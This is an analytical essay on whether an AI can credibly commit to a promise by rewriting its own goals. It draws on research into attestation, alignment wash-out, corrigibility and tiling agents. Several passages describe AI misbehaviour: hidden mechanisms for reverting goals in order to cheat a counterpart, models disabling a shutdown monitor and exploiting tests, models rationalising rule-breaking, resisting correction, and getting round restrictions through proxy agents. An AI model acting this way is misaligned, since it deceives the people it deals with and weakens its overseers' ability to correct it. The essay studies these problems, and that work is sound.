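Alice could ask for evidence of how the AI was produced instead of examining the finished AI. The forum post suggests this for delegates. A principal could deploy an agent for a single bargaining situation and let an observer see the details of its training. The observer would then learn what the agent had been trained to do without having to interpret its internal workings.

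If Alice can't be present, she could rely on a record of the starting weights, the training examples in order, the settings, any random choices and the final weights. An auditor could repeat the training from the record and check whether the result matches. Repeating all of a full-sized model's training would be extremely expensive, but a rewrite by fine-tuning on a few thousand examples is short enough to repeat in full. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the auditor would have to tolerate small discrepancies, which would leave the AI a little room to hide something.

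Special hardware can let the auditor avoid repeating any of the work. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program even from the computer's owner. *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains that it also supports remote attestation, which gives outsiders cryptographic proof that a specific program is running in a genuine protected area. The proof can include a fingerprint of an AI model, a short code calculated from its weights that changes if the weights do. In principle, the same hardware could certify which examples went into a training run and which weights came out.

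The protection slows computation fairly little. *Conditional Recall* cites measurements showing a loss of speed within 7% on Nvidia's Hopper chips. However, researchers have extracted secrets from protected areas by observing memory use, the timing of operations, or the effects of instructions the processor runs in advance. An attacker who obtained the secret key that signs the proofs could forge them. Alice also has to trust the company that made the chip.

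Attestation helps most with Alice's second question, whether the system she examined is the one that will act. She can test a model, note its fingerprint, and later demand proof that the same model is deciding about her reward. Without that proof, she could test a copy perfectly and still not know whether the model she tested is the one deciding. A commenter on the forum post had thought that checking a network was of little use when an AI could modify itself or build a successor. He similarly came to believe that checking would be enough in some situations if the AI also committed to using that network, for example through a blockchain.

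A training record or an attested training run gives Alice less evidence about the disposition itself. It proves that certain examples changed certain weights, but she still has to infer how the resulting model will behave. She has reason to be careful, because in the fine-tuning experiments, training on flawed code changed models in ways that nobody could have predicted from the examples. Even a complete and accurate record of Nadaf's failed edits would have misled anyone who took it as proof that the edits worked.

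The record also doesn't cover what the AI was like before the record begins. Suppose the AI already tended to cheat on deals worth more than a million dollars. Training it on a thousand small payments might not change that tendency, since fine-tuning seems to have its largest effects on situations similar to the training examples. If the AI wrote the examples itself, as in Zweiger and colleagues' system, it could leave out the cases where it meant to cheat. Alice would do better to write some of the examples herself or have a third party do it. She would also want to see the instructions, tools and memory the AI will have when it acts, because a model with the same weights can behave differently under different instructions.

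Hidden copies are the hardest problem for either method. *Conditional Recall*, which is about agents that promise to forget information, notes that a program could keep a secret copy unless technology prevents it. Similarly, an attested, well-tested AI might sincerely intend to pay Alice after its rewrite while an unmodified copy on another machine holds the password to the account. Inspecting the rewritten AI cannot rule out such a copy.

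Alice could partly get round this by having the reward paid into an account that releases funds only on instructions from a model with the agreed fingerprint, so a copy with different weights couldn't spend it. For a simple deal, a smart contract is better because it needs no rewrite. A verified rewrite is worth the extra trouble only when a simple program can't check whether Alice kept her side of the deal.

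### Whether AIs could check each other better than people can

Some writers expect AIs to solve these problems among themselves while people remain unable to check an AI's commitments. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a deal in which people let a young AI that they could still shut down grow into a superintelligence. In return, the AI would devote a significant share of the universe's resources to a future that people would consider wonderful. Even if the AI could bind itself, the site argues, people couldn't distinguish that case from one in which it was lying, mistaken or deluding itself, and this is enough to ruin the deal for both sides.

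Two superintelligences might solve the verification problem by reading each other's reasoning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a formal version of this idea in 2014. In its model, programs that can read each other's code play a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. One program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

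Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if they are written in different programming languages. Each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and the other's choice depends on a proof about the first. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, guarantees that these proofs exist despite the circularity. Another program, PrudentBot, also cooperates with opponents that provably cooperate with it, except that it betrays some that would cooperate whatever it did.

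If Alice could play the promise game as FairBot does, she would play Nice only after proving that the AI would pay, so the AI would gain if she could prove this about it. According to the site, people can't produce such a proof. To check a promise that the AI must keep after it becomes a superintelligence, they would also have to predict how it would reason by then, which is harder than learning what it intends today.

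The site compares people's position to that of someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman wants $8,000. She should buy only if she is at least 80% sure the car works. If half the salesmen are honest and she can't tell which, a car is worth $5,000 to her on average, so she should refuse to buy from any of them, and the honest ones lose their sales too.

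The salesmen in the story can also tell who understands cars, so they offer working cars to mechanics and broken ones to everyone else. According to the site, a real AI would probably do the same and keep its deals only with those who can tell whether it will. For Alice this is worse than a market with a fixed share of cheats, because the AI's good reputation among experts is no evidence of how it will treat her. Other AIs could truthfully report that it always keeps its word to them.

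The site argues that if an AI offered people tools for reading its weights, they couldn't tell whether the tools worked. An AI that isn't very intelligent may be wrong about how it will later think, and a very intelligent one could probably build a tool that fools them. The site adds that mathematical proof wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody knows a theorem that could be proved about an AI acting in an unknown environment and would also mean that the AI will be good for everyone.

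This last objection is weaker against a small promise. "Give the reward if Alice plays Nice" is far easier to define than being good for everyone, though no one can currently prove that a large neural network will do it. Even according to the site, weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if their training has made them talk like honourable people and that way of talking still controls much of what they do. The site's case is strongest when one side will eventually be able to ignore the other, which is also when a rewrite would be most useful.

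The forum post is sceptical about the other half of the claim, that AIs could verify one another. It says little about promises between AIs and people, and it is several years old, but its doubts apply to the networks developers build today. Capable AIs may be as opaque to each other as human brains are to other humans, and they may differ from one another far more than people do. Humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them for living together, so they might be better at recognising honesty than AIs that different developers trained by different methods.

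Greater ability may help less with verification than it seems to. People can't fully predict the behaviour of a nematode worm with 302 neurons, although their own brains have about 86 billion. A commenter objected that this comparison is unfair, because scientists know how the worm's neurons connect but not how strong the connections are, whereas an AI could obtain another network's complete weights. He thought advanced AIs would quite possibly find it easier to examine a network than to hide intentions in one. According to the post, the difficulty probably depends on how unequal the two sides are. If one AI is more capable overall, or just understands some field better, it may be able to hide its intentions from the other.

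The post considers ways AIs could still come to trust each other. They might rebuild themselves to be more readable because readable agents get better deals, in which case early AIs would be bad at binding themselves but their successors would be good at it. They might also jointly build a much more powerful system whose only goal is to check everyone's commitments. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* mentions a similar solution, in which two superintelligences supervise the building of a third that both trust, and gradually hand it power. Either system would have to use fewer resources than the deals it made possible were worth. In a single promise game, Alice gains 2 points from a credible promise and the AI gains 4, so the check is worth at most 6 points to them combined.

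Trust might also pass along a chain. If one AI understands a second because they share components, and the second knows a third from long experience, the first can rely on the third through the second. Each added link makes the chain less reliable. If every link is 80% reliable and a single failure breaks the chain, Alice could rely on a chain of four links (41% reliable) but not on one of five (33%, just under her threshold).

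Most of these checks need the other party's help, which favours promises over threats. Alice will gladly spend an hour testing an AI that says it has rewritten itself to pay her. If it says it has rewritten itself to punish her, she gains by refusing to check, since she can more easily ignore a threat she hasn't verified. The forum post concludes that it may be much easier for AIs to commit to cooperation than to extortion, except where the threat relies on a crude device that anyone can understand at a glance.

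Together, the two sources suggest that verification depends on the gap between the checker and the AI being checked, and on how much access the checker has. A developer can hold an AI's weights, run thousands of copies in invented situations and erase their memories afterwards, whereas a rival's AI usually sees only the messages it receives. For now, the people who built an AI may therefore be better able to check its promises than another AI. Their advantage shrinks as the AI gets better at recognising tests, because the number of tests they need grows without limit. A customer like Alice has neither the weights nor the copies, and the developer may share the AI's interest in cheating her, so she would need an auditor with the developer's access and no stake in the deal.

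## Whether the rewrite can be made irreversible

Suppose Alice has checked the AI and found that it really has lowered its score for cheating her to 5. She still has to play Nice first and then wait for her reward, and in the meantime the AI might revert, meaning that it returns to its earlier goals or behaviour. A rewrite is irreversible to the extent that it resists any reversion the rewritten AI does not choose. (An AI that thinks again and changes its goals voluntarily raises a different problem.)

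The rewrite could be undone in three ways. The AI could arrange the reversal beforehand, someone could load a stored copy of the old weights, or the developer or owner could train the AI back, on purpose or by accident.

If a reverted AI always cheats, Alice should play Nice as long as the chance of a reversion before she gets her reward is at most 2/3, or 1/4 if being cheated would leave her at −5. This chance grows over time, so the table shows how many whole years she could wait.

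| Chance of reversion each year | Longest wait if being cheated leaves her at 0 | Longest wait if it leaves her at −5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 109 years | 28 years |
| 10% | 10 years | 2 years |
| 25% | 3 years | 1 year |
| 50% | 1 year | Under a year |

### Why the earlier self would want to come back

An AI no longer needs its new goal once others have responded to it, and Miller and colleagues point out that it could then fool them by switching back to its old one. In the promise game, the best plan by the old scoring is to hold the new goal while Alice is looking and drop it after she has moved but before the reward is due, which scores 8. The rewritten AI wouldn't want to change back, so the earlier self would need a hidden mechanism that works without its successor's consent.

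As with the AI that empties the account in advance, examining this AI's goals would not expose the trick, because for now it does prefer to pay.

If Alice finds the mechanism with probability *g* and then plays Mean, the plan is worth 8 − 6*g* to the old AI. This beats the 6 points from an honest rewrite when *g* is below 1/3. But the rewritten AI will look for the mechanism too, because it now prefers to pay. If it has an even chance of finding and disabling the mechanism in time, the plan is worth 7 − 5*g*, which beats an honest rewrite only when *g* is below 1/5.

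How hard the rewritten AI searches for a mechanism that could revert it depends on how much it would lose from a reversion. It scores paying at 6 and cheating at 5, so it would lose only 1 point if it reverted and cheated. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that such a mechanism exists, the search is worth at most 0.1 points to it. If it scored cheating at −10, the search would be worth up to 1.6 points. Alice therefore has a reason to ask for a much larger penalty for cheating than is needed to make the AI prefer paying.

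An honest AI also has to search. In the story that opens Miller and colleagues' paper, the paperclip AGI has really come to care about people, and it remembers its past self as not clever enough to have planned a return to its old goals. But its past self might have falsified those memories, so the AGI uses a lot of computing power on a search. It briefly considers destroying itself, then decides that the risk is too small to justify doing so.

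Miller and colleagues expect many AGIs to take such precautions against reversion, whatever their goals. The precautions make a rewrite worth less to the AI, and so does other agents' fear of a reversion, which makes them trust the AI less. Suppose the precautions lower the AI's payoff by 1 point, and Alice's fear halves the chance that she plays Nice after a genuine rewrite. The gain from rewriting then falls from 4 points to 1.

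### Stored copies

Changing the weights an AI runs on doesn't erase the old ones. Developers usually keep earlier versions of a model, with good reason, since fine-tuning can change much more than they intended. If they used LoRA, the original weights remain alongside the added ones. Anyone who downloaded an open-weight model before its rewrite also has the old version. Restoring a stored copy needs no training and brings back the old AI exactly.

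A stored copy of the original AI, like a hidden copy that is already running, is almost impossible to rule out by inspecting the rewritten AI. It is also easier to hide than a running copy, because it does nothing until someone loads it.

Storing a copy of the AI's old weights makes the rewrite a smaller loss by the old goal's standards, because the AI can return to that goal later. The copy need not hurt Alice, who only needs the rewrite to last until she has her reward. The AI could give the copy to an independent keeper, who would return it then. Alice would still have to trust that the keeper held the only copy.

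The account that opens only for the agreed fingerprint would also help here. A restored AI could leave Alice unpaid but couldn't spend the money, so restoring the old weights would gain its owner nothing.

### How long trained changes last

Retraining can undo a promise unintentionally. Developers update their models repeatedly, and the new training may have nothing to do with Alice. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) calls the gradual loss of a trained behaviour under later, harmless training "wash-out". The researchers continued training two versions of Qwen3-32B, which others had trained to behave better, on unrelated material. Both recovered general ability and drifted back towards their original misbehaviour. The version that had also been trained on documents about the intended behaviour before its alignment training drifted less, but the researchers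 ran this comparison only once.

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation based on the amount of data. A language model first learns from an enormous body of text, in a stage called pre-training, and developers then shape its behaviour with a much smaller set of examples. Ji and colleagues treat the model as a program that compresses data and must divide limited capacity between the two sets. In their theory, a little further training disturbs the model's fit to each set in inverse proportion to the set's size, so the fit to the smaller set is disturbed far more. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same pull.

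The first experiment compared training a model forwards, to a later stage of its fine-tuning, with training it backwards, to an earlier stage. It covered three models and three datasets, with three pairs of stages for each combination. Training backwards gave a lower error in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly (0.1719 against 0.1721).

In the second experiment, models that had received more examples of good behaviour behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when trained on bad behaviour. The decline then slowed as they approached their pre-trained behaviour. This rebound was stronger in larger models and those with more pre-training. If the pattern holds at a much larger scale, the most capable AIs would find it hardest to bind themselves by fine-tuning. However, the models had at most 13 billion weights, and Ji and colleagues did not verify the theory's assumption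 that the training data has a particular statistical form.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the theory to individual training examples and links the return to earlier behavior mostly to examples that conflict with the aligned model's own predictions. A developer who wanted to protect the promise might therefore check new training data for examples that reward breaking promises.

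Very few such examples may be needed. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) set up a choice much like the one in the promise game. Their models assigned ships to trade routes and could either follow a charter of rules or take the cheapest offer. Following the charter cost about 1.5 times as much on average. They trained a model on a large collection of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the same ship satisfied the charter and maximized profit.

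When the two recommendations later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) to favour profit reduced this to 13%. A model trained to value profit shifted less easily. It chose profit 92% of the time, and 46% after the same share of its examples was changed to favour the charter. The model shifted away from the charter also became more sensitive to price, following the charter less often as the extra cost rose.

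In conversation, this model still knew the charter, and it said it preferred rules to profit about as often as the model that followed the charter did. An AI that would now cheat Alice could still sound sincere when it told her it meant to keep its promise. Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may differ from those of leading AI companies.

Training that steadily rewards the opposite behaviour is a tougher test. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught gpt-oss-20b, a 20-billion-weight model, to follow a short constitution, then rewarded it for breaking one of the rules. Halfway through, models with the constitution broke the rule in 60% of test cases, compared with 82% for the model without it. By the end, the rates were about the same. Rewarding the models for following the constitution during some of the later training slowed the change, but the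 rate of rule-breaking still reached 65%.

The rule doesn't seem to have caused the delay, because a model taught the constitution without that rule resisted the later training about as well. Explaining the reasons for the rules made little difference either. Some effects of the earlier training did survive, such as a lower rate of cheating on tasks unlike those in the later training.

The constitution also affected how the models justified breaking the rule. In 92% of violations, they argued in their reasoning that the rules didn't cover the case, compared with 34% for the model without the constitution. An AI retrained to cheat Alice might likewise claim to be keeping its promise while arguing that her move hadn't counted as Nice.

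*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) tested much simpler learners that had almost stopped breaking a code of conduct, then moved them to an environment that favoured breaking it. Some broke the code more than 99% of the time after meeting each situation only five times. But a network that kept training on its old experience as well as the new broke it at most 0.01% of the time. When the bad environment came first, even a learner that kept all its old experience still broke the code about 10% of the time after a period of good training ten times as long.

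These results suggest that the promise would last if someone kept training the AI on it, so its durability would depend on whoever controls the training. The simplest safeguard is to stop all training until the AI has paid Alice, and its fingerprint would show whether anyone had broken that agreement. But a frozen model would miss corrections and improvements, which could be a serious drawback over ten years.

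Some training methods seem to give more durable results. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded a model for traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction in realistic conversations, then fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. Its scores on three tests of general good behaviour fell by 0.08, 0.07 and 0.16 points, while those of a comparison model without the training in good traits fell by 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27. The first model had also received a large amount of other training that the comparison model had not, so Jagadeesh and colleagues can't tell which of the two made the difference.

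The protection was weak on medical advice itself, where scores fell by 0.31 and 0.21 points instead of 0.35 and 0.30. General good character survived much better than the specific behaviour that the later training targeted. This is a problem for a promise to Alice, because anyone who wanted to undo the promise would target it specifically.

A model may stay without a capability longer if it never had it than if the capability was removed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models pre-trained on data with dangerous material filtered out resisted more fine-tuning than earlier studies had used to test safeguards. An AI that already has the skill can't bind itself this way, because the filtering happens before the AI exists. Its developer would have to train a new model from the start.

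These methods are difficult to rank because, as *TamperBench* (2026) notes, studies of durable safeguards use different tests and measures. None of the studies tested a way to make a promise last, and none gives the yearly chance of reversion that Alice would need.

### When nobody can correct the AI

If a developer found a way to make a rewrite permanent, mistakes would be permanent too. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives three reasons why people might need to change an AI's goal, and each could apply to a promise. They might have specified the goal badly, for example by defining Nice so loosely that a fraudster qualifies. The AI might have learned something other than what they specified, as happened in many of the fine-tuning experiments. Or they might come to want something different, perhaps after learning that Alice planned to use the reward to hurt someone.

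An AI is corrigible if it lets its overseers correct, retrain or shut it down. Goal preservation gives most AIs a reason to resist this. Alice would like to rely on that resistance, since an AI that wants to pay her will protect that preference from being reversed. But the same motive would lead it to protect the preference from its overseers too. An AI that scored cheating at −10 would search harder for the mechanism its earlier self had hidden, and would also lose more if a developer corrected it.

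Hudson's proposal converts almost any goal into a corrigible version. It first lets the AI refuse any update without penalty, so that the AI has no reason to spend effort preventing updates in other ways. It then gives the AI a new goal, which scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the AI had refused all updates. Finally, it adds a small bonus, *δ*, for accepting updates. The score for action *a* in situation *s* is *Q*(*s*, *a*, refuse), plus *δ* if the AI accepts updates, where *Q* is the expected total value under the original goal.

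Hudson illustrates this with an AI that has to reach a target and may be asked to shut down on the way. It can go straight to the target or take a detour to press a button that blocks shutdown requests. The figures below are invented, with *δ* set at 0.5.

| Route | Response to a shutdown request | Score under the original goal | Score under the corrigible version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Refuses | 10 | 10 |
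| Straight | Accepts | 5 | 10.5 |
| Detour to the button | Refuses | 9 | 9 |
| Detour to the button | Accepts | 9 | 9.5 |

The AI goes straight under both goals, but it refuses to shut down under the original and accepts shutdown under the corrigible version. It receives each score when it chooses an action, before the action has any effect, so it can't raise the score by tampering with its goal afterwards.

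Hudson proves that this does not reduce performance until someone requests an update, provided that the world responds to the AI's actions in the same way regardless of its goal. The promise game does not meet that condition because Alice responds to the goal itself. Hudson expects such cases to favour corrigible AIs, since people will be more willing to cooperate with them. That seems right for the overseers, but Alice might think that somebody else can cancel a corrigible AI's promise after she has moved.

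The proposal also has a version for AIs that create other agents. It sets a penalty for creating a non-corrigible agent that is larger than any possible gain. Hudson notes that changing an AI's goal can be seen as shutting it down and replacing it with a different agent. On that view, this version would forbid the AI to lock itself into a promise its overseers couldn't undo, but would let it make one they could undo. This version relies on a list of the actions that create non-corrigible agents, which nobody has yet written.

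### A promise that overseers can still cancel

Hudson's definition of corrigibility covers only updates that arrive through designated channels. A corrigible AI may resist all other updates, so it could protect its promise from changes by a thief or its earlier self while still letting its overseers change it. The promise would also bind the AI against its own wishes, as long as the AI couldn't use the overseers' channel itself.

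In one experiment, Hudson tested a simple form of this separation. An agent in a small simulated grid had to pass two tiles that could shut it down. Only one was a designated shutdown channel, and the agent was supposed to obey it and disable the other. With both tiles active, agents with the corrigible goal accepted the designated shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs. This was close to the maximum, since the signal came only 90% of the time. None of the four alternative training methods exceeded 10%.

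Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the corrigible goal in their instructions. The models could pass their coding tasks only by exploiting the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time under the ordinary goal and 1% of the time under the corrigible one. They still cheated on about 90% of the tasks. The instructions made them accept oversight but didn't make them any more honest, so Alice would need both the promise and the corrigibility.

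Jagadeesh and colleagues found that their specially trained model resisted instructions selectively based on their content, whereas Hudson's agent did so based on the channel they came through. Instructions to act as a harmful medical adviser lowered the specially trained model's average score by 0.12 points, compared with 0.25 for an ordinary model, while instructions to act as a careful adviser helped both about equally. An AI that judged instructions by content might refuse a correction from its overseers if it thought the correction was wrong.

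Overseers who can still update the AI put Alice in the same position as an owner who can switch it off. She should play Nice only if the chance that they cancel the promise before she gets her reward is at most 2/3. An owner who values outcomes as the AI originally did would always cancel, while an independent body with no stake in the deal might rarely do so. Hudson warns that the power to update an AI could serve private interests, and recommends care over who has it and which updates they may make.

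A deposit could help where the owner has to keep this power. Suppose the owner puts 2.5 points into a smart contract that pays Alice if the AI's fingerprint changes before she receives her reward. Cancelling the promise to cheat would then bring the owner 5.5 points, compared with 6 for keeping it, so the owner would leave the AI alone. If the AI turned out to be dangerous, the owner could still correct it and lose the deposit. Alice would get 2.5 points after a correction, which is more than the 1 point from playing Mean but less than the reward, so she would have no reason to provoke a correction.

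A deposit that pays out if the AI's weights change suits promises such as a year of good-faith work, because a program can easily detect that change but can't judge the work. It doesn't protect the person relying on the promise if the owner switches the AI off, unless the contract also pays out when the AI stops running.

If overseers can still reverse the rewrite, this should weaken an AI's threats more than its promises. Decent overseers would rarely have a reason to stop the AI from paying Alice, but they would usually want to stop it from punishing her. She could therefore take its promise seriously and largely ignore its threat, even if the AI had rewritten itself in the same way to back both.

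## Whether the rewritten agent would keep its new goals

Suppose no hidden mechanism, stored copy or later training brings the old AI back. The rewritten AI can still rewrite itself again, and once Alice has played Nice, the AI no longer needs her trust. Whether she gets her reward then depends on how the AI regards its new goal.

An agent is reflectively stable if, on examining its own goals and reasoning, it would choose to keep them. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) make this precise by comparing an earlier version of an agent with a later one. The earlier version trusts the later version if it would choose not to modify the later version when given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if earlier versions always trust later ones, so that the properties repeat over time.

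Trust of this kind depends on which modifications are available to the AI. It might refuse to return to its old goal and still accept a third goal that a stranger proposes. Demski and colleagues also think it implausible that a desirable property would usually tile (persist through self-modification) by itself, so a proof has to cover a description of the whole agent. To judge how long the AI will want to pay her, Alice also needs to know what else it wants and how it evaluates its own future.

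### Goal preservation after the rewrite

The rewritten AI scores paying Alice at 6 and cheating her at 5. After she has played Nice, it considers restoring its old score of 8 for cheating. It predicts that it would then cheat, which is worse than paying by its current goals, so it leaves the score alone. Goal preservation, which would have made the original AI refuse a rewrite at this stage, now keeps the rewritten AI from undoing the one it made.

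Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would keep its new goals. Their hedonistic agent, which scores the future by the goal it will have by then, would restore the old score of 8 points for cheating. Similarly, someone who keeps promises only to avoid guilt would gladly take a pill that removed it, but someone who cares about the person they promised would not.

An AI that adopted a fixed rule without changing its goal would prefer to drop the rule once Alice has moved. It would keep the rule only if the rule also forbids its own deletion, or if the AI's decision theory recommends paying.

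Even after rewriting its goal, an AI would resist only further changes that look worse by the new goal. Its penalty for breaking the promise outweighs only small temptations, so a large enough bribe would persuade it to drop the promise, because accepting would serve the new goal better.

### Two sensible rewrites with a bad result

Miller and colleagues describe how an agent could lose everything it first wanted through changes it made willingly. One AGI wants only paperclips and another wants only thumbtacks. To trust each other, both rewrite their utility functions to give half the weight to each product, and each expects the alliance to bring more of what it originally wanted. They then meet a powerful third AGI that likes thumbtacks and detests paperclips, and it credibly threatens war unless they adopt its goal.

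| Outcome | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Score by the paperclip maker's first goal | Score by the shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Alliance | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| The allies fight the third AGI | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| The allies adopt the third AGI's goal | 0 | 60 | 0 | 30 |

The first rewrite raises the paperclip maker's score on its original goal from 10 to 30. When the ultimatum comes, it surrenders, because surrender scores 30 on the shared goal and war scores 15. It now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, an outcome that scores 0 on its original goal, which is worse than if it had never made an ally.

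Goal preservation didn't prevent this because the third AGI responded to the goal itself. Demski and colleagues have to exclude such cases to prove that one kind of updateless agent never has anything to gain by modifying itself. They assume that the world is "fair", meaning that the agent's payoff depends only on how it behaves and not on how it thinks. The third AGI is unfair in this sense, and so is Alice if she looks at the AI's scores instead of asking what it would do. If partners reward visible changes of goal, an AI has a reason to make its first promise, but the next partner can then ask for something that conflicts with that promise.

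Miller and colleagues' remedy is for the paperclip maker to include in its first rewrite a massive penalty for any later change that would leave it worse off by its original goal. If it did this with every rewrite, it would change its goal only when the change was an improvement by every goal it had ever held. In the table, surrender scores 0 and war scores 15 by the original goal, so the paperclip maker would fight.

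The remedy protects the old goal, but the AGI's partners care about the new one. The original AGI might also want to prevent further restrictions on its future self, so that its future self stays free to do whatever produces paperclips. Miller and colleagues point out that others will trust a rewrite less if the AGI, acting on its earlier goals, made the new one easier to change. The thumbtack maker has little reason to rely on an ally that could stop valuing thumbtacks at its next rewrite.

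A veto can only block changes, so it couldn't erase that fondness by itself. But a partner who finds that the AGI still stores and consults its old goal may doubt that the veto only blocks changes. The veto can also block changes the partner would welcome. Suppose cheating Alice becomes more tempting after she has moved, and the AI considers raising its penalty for cheating to make sure it pays her. By the original goal, a higher penalty now only prevents a profitable betrayal, so the veto forbids it.

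The veto also protects only the agent that has it. Under the thumbtack maker's original goal, surrender is worth 60 and war 15, so the thumbtack maker would pass its own test and go over to the third AGI. To hold the alliance together, each ally would also have to give the other's original goal a veto.

### Erosion under competition

A series of small rewrites could also gradually remove a goal. Miller and colleagues expect this in a highly competitive world, where AGIs would give up almost all of their original goals to influence others. One of the three researchers illustrates this to game theory students with a story about a starving city. Lord Voldemort destroys the city's remaining food and offers to end the hunger of the 70% of residents who mutilate themselves the most. Residents compete to injure themselves more severely until the survivors are barely better off than the dead.

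Competition would affect some promises more than others. A general habit of keeping promises attracts partners, so an AGI that lost it would fall behind, at least where others could see the loss. Keeping a promise to someone who has nothing left to offer uses resources without directly helping the AGI compete, just as making paperclips for their own sake would. Whether the AGI kept such promises would depend on how much its potential partners noticed, and cared about, its treatment of people who could no longer benefit it.

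The prediction depends on the four assumptions that define this world. Competition for survival would ease if a few AGIs had divided the resources among themselves. AGIs may also not have equal technology until the distant future. Miller and colleagues argue that if useful knowledge has a limit, everyone may eventually reach it, but until then an AGI with a technological lead can survive with goals that put it at some disadvantage.

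The assumption that falling slightly behind is fatal is especially hard to meet. Suppose an AGI starts out the same size as its rivals, but keeping an old goal makes it shrink by 1% a year relative to them. It will be about 90% of their size after ten years and 37% after a hundred. This decline kills it only if the rivals can take what it already has, or if it needs a fixed share of total resources to survive. The AGI could easily keep a promise due within ten years, even if competition would eliminate the goal behind it over centuries.

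The argument assumes that the AGIs won't coordinate, yet AGIs that can bind themselves by rewriting their goals could promise each other to keep at least half of their original ones. An AGI has to let others see its goals to win partners through them, which also makes it easier to catch anyone who breaks the agreement. Miller and colleagues recognise this, but reply that an AGI could break the agreement in a way that only one neighbour sees, and so win that neighbour's favour. They leave open whether the AGIs would manage to cooperate.

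They also doubt that the original goals would disappear completely. A paperclip maker that had protected its first goal with a veto would accept deep cuts to that goal, since it couldn't make any paperclips if it were destroyed, but it wouldn't agree to abandon paperclips altogether. AGIs also wouldn't necessarily all end up with the same goal. If aggressive AGIs do best against passive ones but ruin each other, a mixture of both would survive.

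### Keeping a promise in name only

An AI could leave its new goal exactly as written and still stop acting on it as Alice expects. It might ask what its earlier self meant by the change. Since that self adopted the promise only to influence Alice, the AI could conclude that a stronger version of its earlier self would never have made the promise, and that respecting its earlier self's wishes means dropping it. To prevent this, the rewrite would have to give the earlier self no authority over what the new goal means.

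An AI's goal can lose its meaning as the AI learns more, even if the AI acts in good faith. Miller and colleagues mention an AGI that wants to maximise the number of souls that go to heaven and then discovers that heaven doesn't exist. A promise to reward Alice depends on ideas such as "Alice", "reward" and "Nice", and the AI might come to understand any of them differently. Khursheed and colleagues' models justified breaking a rule by arguing that it didn't cover the case, which shows how easily motivated interpretation can also strip a goal of its meaning.

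The AI could also have something else do the cheating. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro discussed an AI whose designers try to stop it from improving itself by giving it a revulsion against changing its own source code. If changing itself would serve its goals, he argued, the revulsion "just becomes a problem to solve". The AI might build proxy agents to run the modified computations. Or it might add an interpreted layer, a second program that runs on top of the first, and make its changes there.

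Both methods could get around a badly worded promise. Suppose the AI has given itself a penalty for withholding the reward. It could pay Alice, have a helper without the penalty steal the money back, and end with 8 points. With a second layer, a new program would decide how to use the original weights. The weights themselves would be unchanged, so even the AI's fingerprint would stay the same.

Omohundro was describing an AI whose restriction gets in the way of what it wants. An AI that dislikes *withholding* the reward is in that position, but an AI that dislikes Alice *ending up without* the reward isn't, because the theft would cause the result it wants to avoid. This is a reason to attach the penalty to what happens to Alice instead of to the AI's own act. But the AI might then guard her money against everyone, possibly including Alice if she spends it carelessly, so the promise would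 need a point at which the AI had done its part.

An honest AI can also accidentally create helpers that aren't bound by its promise. If it lets a cheaper program handle its payments, or starts a hundred copies of itself that don't remember the deal, it has to pass the promise on to each of them and make sure they will keep it.

### Trusting one's own successor

An AI that improves itself is in effect building a successor. Agents that rely on mathematical proof find it surprisingly difficult to trust a successor, even one that reasons exactly as they do.

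LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, a short encyclopedia entry, describes an agent that creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. If they all share the same axioms, Löb's theorem, which also allows two FairBots to cooperate, prevents the first agent from proving that whatever the others conclude is true, so it can't use such a proof as a reason to trust them.

Löb's theorem applies to proof systems that can express ordinary arithmetic. It implies that a consistent system of this kind can prove "if this system can prove A, then A is true" only when it can already prove A. If A is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, the quoted sentence amounts to a claim that the system is consistent, and Gödel had already shown that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency. Such a system therefore can't prove in general that its own conclusions, or those of a successor using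 the same rules, are true.

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that may perform an action only after verifying a certain statement. The machine builds an assistant that reasons within the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved the statement. The machine can establish that the statement is provable, but it can't infer from this that the statement is true, so it still can't act. It has to check the assistant's proof line by line, even though the result is already certain.

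The machine's designer can solve this case by letting the machine act when it knows that the statement is provable. That doesn't help when the successor will act by itself, because the first machine must then approve in advance every judgement its successor might make. An AI might never improve itself if it first required proof that its improved self would always judge correctly what it owed Alice.

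Yudkowsky and Herreshoff raised this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent can trust a successor whose rules are weaker than its own, but if every generation is weaker than the last, the agents eventually can't prove anything useful. They found two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of reasoning power. Weaver calls the constructions clever but nonstandard, and thinks their being nonstandard is probably unavoidable.

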